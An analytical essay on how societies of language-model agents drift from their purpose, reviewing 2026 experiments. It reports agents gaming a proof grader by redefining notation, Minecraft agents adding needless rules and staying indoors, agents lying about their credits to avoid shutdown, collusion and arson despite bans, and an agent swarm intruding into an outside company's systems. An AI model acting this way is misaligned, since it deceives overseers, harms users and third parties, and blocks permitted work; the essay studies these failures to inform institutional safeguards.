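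The equation also covers rules that nobody copies, if we count a rule that survives until tomorrow as having one successor and a repealed rule as having none. A society drifts in this sense if its agents repeal useful rules more readily than useless ones. That might happen if useful rules take daily effort to follow while useless ones are easy to ignore.

The boids in Chaturvedi and colleagues' model had no representation of their colony's purpose. Language-model agents can read the purpose of a structure, compare it with what they see, and object. They can therefore raise *c* in the equation from inside the society, as fast as routines spread, which a human inspector can't do. This is probably the best reason to doubt that societies of such agents must drift. But an agent also needs some way to act on its objection, and it has to keep objecting while others benefit from the drift.

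### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Clark (2026) describes the experiment in *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 71 mathematical problems to solve, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. An automatic grader checked their proofs. Every agent's instructions required genuine mathematics and warned that any attempt to get round the grader would earn no credit.

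The agents could post on a public board and send private messages. They also had a shared library that stored the source file of every successful submission. It was evidently meant to let agents build on one another's proofs, but it accepted whatever passed the grader.

For the first 57 minutes this made no difference, and the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then the agent prover-theta found a flaw in the grader. An agent could redefine notation inside its own file so that a hard conjecture became a trivial statement, and then prove that instead. The grader accepted the result, the library displayed it, and other agents copied the method. In the next 27 minutes the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems, about twice as fast as before, although these were probably harder.

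The researchers sorted the agents into four groups by what they did:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 per cent | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5 per cent | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 per cent | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware solvers | 62 per cent | Never learned of it |

A structure can gradually lead agents to act against its purpose even when they understand it. Some of the agents that turned to cheating had seen false proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Others noticed that a problem left the pool as soon as anyone submitted an accepted answer, so hours of honest work could suddenly become worthless. According to Clark, some agents gave up on genuine proofs after repeatedly losing problems to trivial ones.

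The Indian Express reports that the whistleblowers audited false proofs, warned others in public and in private, and proposed fixes to the grader. Prover-beta demanded disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-phi guessed that the exercise might be a test of the agents' honesty, and asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems.

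Of the 38 agents that knew of the flaw and took a side, 24 (63 per cent) objected, while the other 14 used it to finish the problems. The objections did not stop the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints during the run, and agents could not remove a false proof or penalise its author. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating* recommends institutional remedies, such as sanctions that grow with repeated offences.

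The cheating method meets Castelfranchi and Conte's definition of a function unusually well. Agents used it to get credit, but their success also displayed the method in the library, which led to more copies. The agents did not need to intend this effect, and it harmed the user, who wanted mathematics. Genuine proofs entered the library in the same way, but a proof usually helps with only one problem, whereas the cheating method worked on all of them.

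The run supports the second premise in its stronger form. Passing the grader was a good sign of real mathematics until an agent learned how to pass without doing any. After that, the submissions that agents found easiest to copy were worthless. The third premise has weaker support. Agents were told that cheating would be detected, but nobody was watching, so the experiment shows what happened when correction was almost absent. The researchers could test how much correction would have been enough by repeating the experiment and letting objectors suspend a suspicious proof until somebody had checked it.

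It also describes only one run. None of the agents reproduced, so selection could act on the methods, which had successors, but not on the agents. All hundred agents had the same weights and the same ban on cheating, so an agent probably became a cheat or a whistleblower because of what it read, or by chance.

Reproduction could have made matters worse. Suppose the user had created a new population of 100 agents, giving each existing agent successors in proportion to the number of problems credited to it. If the 14 cheats received credit for all of the last 34 problems, they would have produced at least 48 of the new agents. If those successors inherited their parents' notes along with the same weights and instructions as everyone else, they would know the trick from the start. Without the notes, they would be no more likely to cheat than any other agent.

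Such departures also occur outside experiments designed to study them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing together attacked an outside company's systems.

### Fifty agents and one piece of bone meal

In the DeepMind run, some agents broke the rules and got what they wanted. The society in Civ50, an experiment by Y Combinator Labs' *Agents in Games* (2026) with Olam Labs, seems to have had too many rules. Fifty agents running GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a Minecraft world where they needed food and monsters attacked at night. Their only goal was to build a thriving civilisation. They had a directory of all the agents, a shared file space and private messaging.

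The directory soon had an effect its designers presumably did not intend. An agent named Ada was listed first, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to her, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. She received 616 messages during the run, about a tenth of the total and roughly five times an equal share. Agents asked for her approval, and she wrote the plan for the settlement.

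Her position could then have sustained itself, because an agent that receives most of the questions knows most about what the others are doing, which gives them a good reason to ask it again. Showing every agent the names in a different order would test how much depended on the list. If the first messages then went to 50 different agents and a single leader still emerged, the list would explain only why she in particular became leader.

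Twenty-two agents died in the first nights, before the twentieth minute, and the final count was 34 deaths. Death had few consequences, since an agent lost its equipment and reappeared at once. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that after the third night Ada nevertheless told the others to stop exploring far away and wait in lit, closed shelters for safe tasks. Her order protected the colony from attack but reduced its supplies, and food ran short.

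An administration formed around the shortage. An agent called Ines kept a ledger of who was hungry and which chest held which fish. Others became fishers, cooks and food deliverers, and some agents asked permission before removing grass. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat, as Tom's Hardware reports in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*.

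Some of these rules began with a single mishap. Ada threw a roast chicken to Noor, who was hungry, but Esme picked it up and ate it. The agents held a review that blamed nobody and decided that rations must go into chests labelled with the recipient's name. Berliner Zeitung reports that the word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and in 125 after it, 85 of which were warnings.

This looks like Merton's goal displacement, in which safety and orderly distribution replaced a thriving civilisation as the goal. It could also be a series of honest misjudgements. If Ada believed that staying indoors was the quickest way to prosperity, she still had the right goal but a bad plan. The researchers could test which explanation is right by reminding the agents that they lose almost nothing by dying. If the agents went out again, they had overestimated the danger, and if they stayed inside,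 avoiding death had become an end in itself.

The ration ledger may also have served a harmful function by prolonging the food shortage. Waiting indoors would have made food scarce, scarcity would have made the ledger necessary, and asking for rations and permits would have given agents more reasons to wait. The reports are consistent with this loop but don't establish it. Suddenly giving the agents food would be informative, because they should stop using the ledger if they kept it only to manage a shortage.

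The bone meal episode illustrates the problem but explains little of the damage. It occupied four agents for 11 minutes, or 44 of the run's 9,000 agent-minutes, about half of one per cent. The order to stay indoors probably did far more damage, though it sounds much more sensible. Agents can also become this careful without an emergent bureaucracy. Y Combinator's researchers noticed that coding agents also fix on one step or role and become overcautious when something looks risky, so the agents in this run may have had the habit from the start.

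Civ50 was one run with one model. Its 34 deaths caused no turnover because the same agents came back, so no newcomer had to learn that throwing food was forbidden. The colony also had no rivals. If several colonies had competed for the same land, one that accepted a few more deaths and kept its agents fishing might have outgrown this one, and selection between colonies would then have worked against the permits.

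## Assigned structure compared with self-organisation

The agents in Civ50 wrote their own rules about food and safety, and the colony ran short of food. Assigning jobs at the start might have prevented the shortage, or it might only have replaced the agents' bad rules with other bad rules. Designers can give each agent a title, fix the order in which agents act, or decide what agents can do. Experiments with language-model agents have varied all three, and titles appear to matter least.

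### The case for letting agents choose

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) provides the best evidence for self-organisation. It reports more than 25,000 runs with eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic office problems at four levels of difficulty. An easy task, for example, was a security review of a single programming interface. In the hardest, a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director might want incompatible things, and no single answer was correct. A separate language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1.

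She describes four coordination protocols in detail. In a pilot, eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini tried each protocol on tasks from the two hardest levels.

| Protocol | Who decides the roles | What an agent sees before it acts | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses when its turn comes, in a fixed order | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 |
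| Broadcast | All agents announce an intention, then all choose | Everyone's intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The shared protocol gave agents near-total autonomy and did worst, because agents that chose at the same time often took the same role. The sequential protocol scored 44 per cent higher. In later runs with stronger models and groups of 16 agents, it also beat the coordinator by 12 to 14 per cent.

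Agents in the sequential protocol could also decline to take part. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw. In other self-organised runs, about 45 per cent of the agents in groups of 256 stayed idle, and these groups did no worse than groups of 64. Assigning jobs to all 256 agents would have created a lot of unnecessary work.

Dochkina also measured how long roles lasted. Her role stability index, which is high when agents keep the same role from task to task, fell almost to zero when agents chose their roles freely. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names during the experiments. Dochkina concludes that a language-model agent's role is a function that the task calls up, and that the agent can change from architect to analyst without any loss. She therefore rejects fixed roles as a human limitation that designers impose on agents that don't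 share it.

If a role is a pattern that one agent can take over from another, these agents divided the labour within each task but had hardly any roles. This could be an advantage in a society with births and deaths, since an agent that dies leaves no role to fill. But the index may exaggerate how much roles change. If it depends on role names, an agent that goes from "API security reviewer" to "API security auditor" will appear to have changed roles while doing the same work.

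Changing roles is also easy only if agents have little to carry over, and Goldsby's experiments showed that penalties for switching can produce specialists. In another of Dochkina's set-ups, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that matched them. These agents kept their roles, and the index rose from 0.75 in groups of four to 0.91 in groups of 64.

### What the fixed order contributed

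The winning protocol still imposed a working order that none of the agents had chosen. This order let each agent see what the others had actually done, whereas agents under a coordinator worked in parallel from a plan. The protocol may therefore have succeeded as much because agents had better information as because they were free to choose their roles.

Dochkina's comparison of free and fixed roles in groups of eight comes closer to isolating the effect of letting agents choose their roles. Groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, while groups using GLM-5, a weaker model, scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed roles. But GLM-5 gained 12 per cent from the sequential protocol, about as much as the stronger models did. This suggests that seeing finished work helps most models, while choosing a role helps only some, and only slightly.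 A run with a fixed order and preassigned roles would show how much each factor contributes.

Taking turns in order is also slow. If each turn takes one minute, 256 agents need more than four hours to finish a task, and each additional agent adds another minute.

These scores also measure the quality of single answers. Dochkina rated how well answers served the organisation's mission, but Claude and the open model DeepSeek both received the maximum of 4 on the third level of tasks, so the scale could not show whether one group kept to its purpose better than the other. These experiments would not detect a society that gave excellent answers for a week and then gradually adopted another purpose.

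### The case for choosing institutions

A population left to itself may organise in ways that nobody wants. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) opens with an attack in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents from OpenAI's security evaluations coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board. Within days, one agent had taken a key role in assigning tasks, and the group had invented mailboxes, cryptographic signatures, recruiter roles and conventions for vetoing plans. Asaria and colleagues assume that any large population of agents will acquire an organisation, and conclude that designers should provide one explicitly.

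The premise is too strong, because the agents on Moltbook exchanged many messages without coordinating anything. But the argument still holds if designers can't count on a population staying unorganised, and the July attack shows that they can't.

Their own design doesn't assign research tasks to the agents that lead the work, called principal investigators, which compete for computing time. A human "mayor" publishes a call with a brief and a budget, and each investigator either submits a proposal or explains why the work isn't worth doing. Three judges score each proposal separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. Some investigators are sceptics, which can win grants to refute other investigators' results. Sceptics never exchange messages with the agents they check. The procedure resembles the contract net, except that independent judges review the proposals instead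 of a manager choosing among them.

Asaria and colleagues have run this society with about ten thousand agents, a few hundred of them investigators. One of its labs reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. Other labs in the society tested the claim and did not all agree, which is some evidence that the sceptical institutions work. Outside experts have not yet reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues also have not compared their society with an unorganised swarm or a central planner on the same budget, so the case for their institutions still rests on argument and one promising example.

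Agents can get round a good design without breaking its rules. In one episode, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The institutions kept the labs' identities and grants separate, but every lab used the same machines. The July agents had likewise organised through a package cache that nobody had thought of as a meeting place.

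### Titles without powers

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared assigned and unassigned roles in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. A baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. A second prompt specified the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

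The prompts made little difference. Every version produced a bad game with a baffling interface, so a modest benefit from better organisation would have been hard to see in the finished games. The experiment may also have tested prompts more than hierarchy, because a chief executive that can't refuse another agent's code or withhold its budget is much like the ignored coordinator discussed earlier.

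The choice of model mattered much more. Agents submitted changes to the shared code as "pull requests", which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models tested, both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

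Another of Anthropic's experiments is more favourable to self-organisation. Forty-five agents with identical prompts searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview, while independent agents with assigned search areas found 21. But the self-organised group used about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text, so the group's main advantage was its freedom to search elsewhere.

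Searching for flaws is unusually easy to divide among agents, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Building a game is much harder to divide because the parts have to fit together.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, kept the assigned structure constant and varied the model. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Every town had the same roles, such as engineer, scientist and conflict mediator, and the same bans on theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could add rules with 70 per cent of the votes. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

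| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Violence, theft and arson | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly until the collapse | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 |

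These figures come from one representative run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues found broadly the same behaviour in repeat runs. Towns with the same assigned structure could evidently either stay stable or die out. The role was only a description in the prompt and did not limit what an agent could do. A "risk researcher" broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents.

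An agent's neighbours seem to matter too. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The experiment shows that designers can't judge a structure without knowing which agents will live in it. Every town had assigned roles, however, so the experiment can't show whether roles helped.

An orderly society may also be failing in ways its rules don't cover. The Claude town had no violent crime and cast 98 per cent of its votes in favour, but it also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when the ledger showed it still had credits.

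### How much the procedure matters

Procedures that agents have to follow can have large effects. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turned seven historical forms of government into procedures for groups of agents. In the version based on Tang dynasty China, a planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The Mongol version passes work down a chain. In the version based on Edo Japan, an orchestrator gives work to four autonomous domains and combines their results. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 23 short tasks for these three versions and a single agent.

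| Procedure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

The best procedure for one model could be among the worst for another. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected some drafts 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before the reviewer approved anything. With Gemini, five of the seven governments did worse than one agent working alone. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst procedures shrank from about 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12. Each score comes from one pass through the tasks, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

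Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, found a similar sensitivity in a simple market. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. When a central rule matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, agents achieved 88.6 per cent of this gain. When another rule paired buyers and sellers at random and let each make one proposal, they achieved 56.4 per cent.

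Even if every agent proposed its true value or cost, random pairing would achieve only about 84 per cent of the possible gain on average, because a buyer who places a high value on the good is sometimes paired with a high-cost seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this limit with 81 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved only 33 per cent. The pairing rule therefore caused part of the loss, and the rest came from how particular models bargained under it.

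Researchers chose all the procedures in both studies, so neither study compares design with self-organisation. The studies still weaken the case for any fixed design, because the wrong design may do worse than no organisation. Agents that could change their procedure might escape a bad one, such as one that leads to an endless cycle of rejection, but Fei and colleagues kept every institution fixed.

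### Sanctions, votes and fixed rules

If designers can't predict the best structure, they might focus on ways to correct a bad one. Many proposals draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that lasting communities tend to use graduated sanctions, which start small and increase if offences are more serious or repeated.

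*From Firms to Computation* (2025) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. A counter records each player's betrayals, and the penalty for the next one grows in proportion. Suppose that betrayal saves a player one year in prison and that every earlier betrayal adds 0.4 years to the penalty. The fourth betrayal then saves one year but adds 1.2, so the player no longer gains from it. The calculation assumes that players respond to incentives and doesn't test whether language-model agents do.

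*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced sanctions. Pairs of agents acted as firms that decided how much of several goods to produce. They could raise their profits by dividing the market between them, which harms customers. Without intervention, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs. A ban written into the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion. In the third version, software monitored the market, applied published sanctions and offered offenders a way back to good standing. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6 per cent of those runs.

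That is strong evidence for enforcement in this market, but weaker evidence for graduated sanctions in particular, because the successful version combined monitoring, penalties and public rules. A comparison with a fixed fine would show whether increasing the penalty for repeat offences helps. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) likens a limit on how much one powerful agent can harvest to a graduated sanction, but a limit removes an option and does not change with repeat offences.

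Sanctions may also fail to deter agents, because an agent that starts each task with an empty memory can't learn from its last punishment. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) therefore proposes escalating sanctions, from warnings to slower access, suspended privileges and finally a ban, so that the later steps contain the damage even if the agent learns nothing. Sanctions were likewise only a recommendation in the DeepMind study of cheating on proofs.

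Researchers have observed collective rule-making in agents but have hardly tested its benefits. The Claude agents in *Emergence World* voted to adopt 32 new articles, but there was no comparable Claude town without voting, so the voting may not explain why the town was stable. Experiments with people give a reason to expect some benefit. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Ostrom and others which found that people comply better with rules they make themselves than with identical rules imposed by someone else. The paper proposes a society in which agents write operating rules as programs that run automatically, and describes a pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to evaluate it.

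The operating rules in this proposal are subordinate to core rules that only humans can change. Dochkina proposes a similar structure with three rings. Humans alone control the mission and values in the innermost ring. They also approve changes to the standards in the middle ring, while agents are free to adjust their working methods in the outer ring. She describes it as a theoretical model that still needs testing.

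The existing experiments suggest that a core rule's effect depends mainly on whether designers enforce it in software or only state it in text. Akkil and colleagues wrote the ban on arson into the constitution, the prompt and the description of the arson tool, and agents still set fires. By contrast, agents could vote only in the town hall, because the software rejected votes from anywhere else. The designers could have prevented arson just as firmly by leaving out the tool, but then they could not have tested whether agents would obey the ban. Enforcement in software works only for harms that designers can identify in advance. Checks on single actions would not easily catch an agent that lies about its credits, because the lie is an ordinary message.

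### What reproduction changes

No agents were born during any of these experiments, so the results do not show whether a structure keeps its purpose as its members change. Anthropic notes that the assumptions behind human coordination may not hold for agents, because people can copy or repurpose an agent at will. Several of the remedies rely on such assumptions.

Newcomers can get rules only by inheriting or learning them. If children learn the rules only from their parents, mistakes accumulate, as they do when a goal passes down a chain of handovers. If every newcomer instead reads one central rulebook, one generation's mistakes don't affect the next. But the rulebook has to be secure, because one bad edit will mislead everyone born afterwards. An artifact in *TerraLingua* would be a poor place to keep it, since any reader could rewrite or destroy it.

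Graduated sanctions fail if children start with a clean record. An agent that faces its fourth penalty can create a child, let the child commit the next offence and share the proceeds. To prevent this, the society would have to attach the record to the whole family or to someone outside it. Ruan and Zhang propose that each new agent inherit a link to a responsible human, who receives the rewards and penalties for what the agent does. This works only if the human can't set up a new identity as easily as an agent can create a child.

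Votes are vulnerable in the same way. In a society of ten where new rules need 70 per cent of the votes, a faction of three can't pass anything alone. If its members can freely create loyal children with votes, 14 children would give the faction 17 of the 24 votes, just over 70 per cent. A limit on who may create agents is therefore as much a part of the constitution as the voting threshold. Withholding the vote from new agents for a time would only delay a patient faction.

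Asaria and colleagues rely on a pool of computing that a human controls to limit their agents. They point out that a society able to improve its own institutions could rewrite its calls, invitations and reviews, because these are all text, but couldn't enlarge the pool. In a reproducing society, a fixed pool would also limit how many agents can run at once, without anyone having to judge each birth. But it wouldn't determine whose children fill the pool, so the fastest-reproducing family could still crowd out the rest unless each family had its own limit.

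*Emergence World* allowed a new agent to be created only through a proposal that won 70 per cent of the votes. This protects a town of ten against a faction that wants to multiply, but it also makes a shrinking town harder to repopulate. With three survivors, two votes are only 67 per cent, so any one of them can block a birth if all three vote.

Agents in the mixed town tried to replace their dead. They proposed a newcomer called Lux, prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to greet it. The town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. No town created an agent in 15 days, so nobody has yet seen how this limit works in a growing population.
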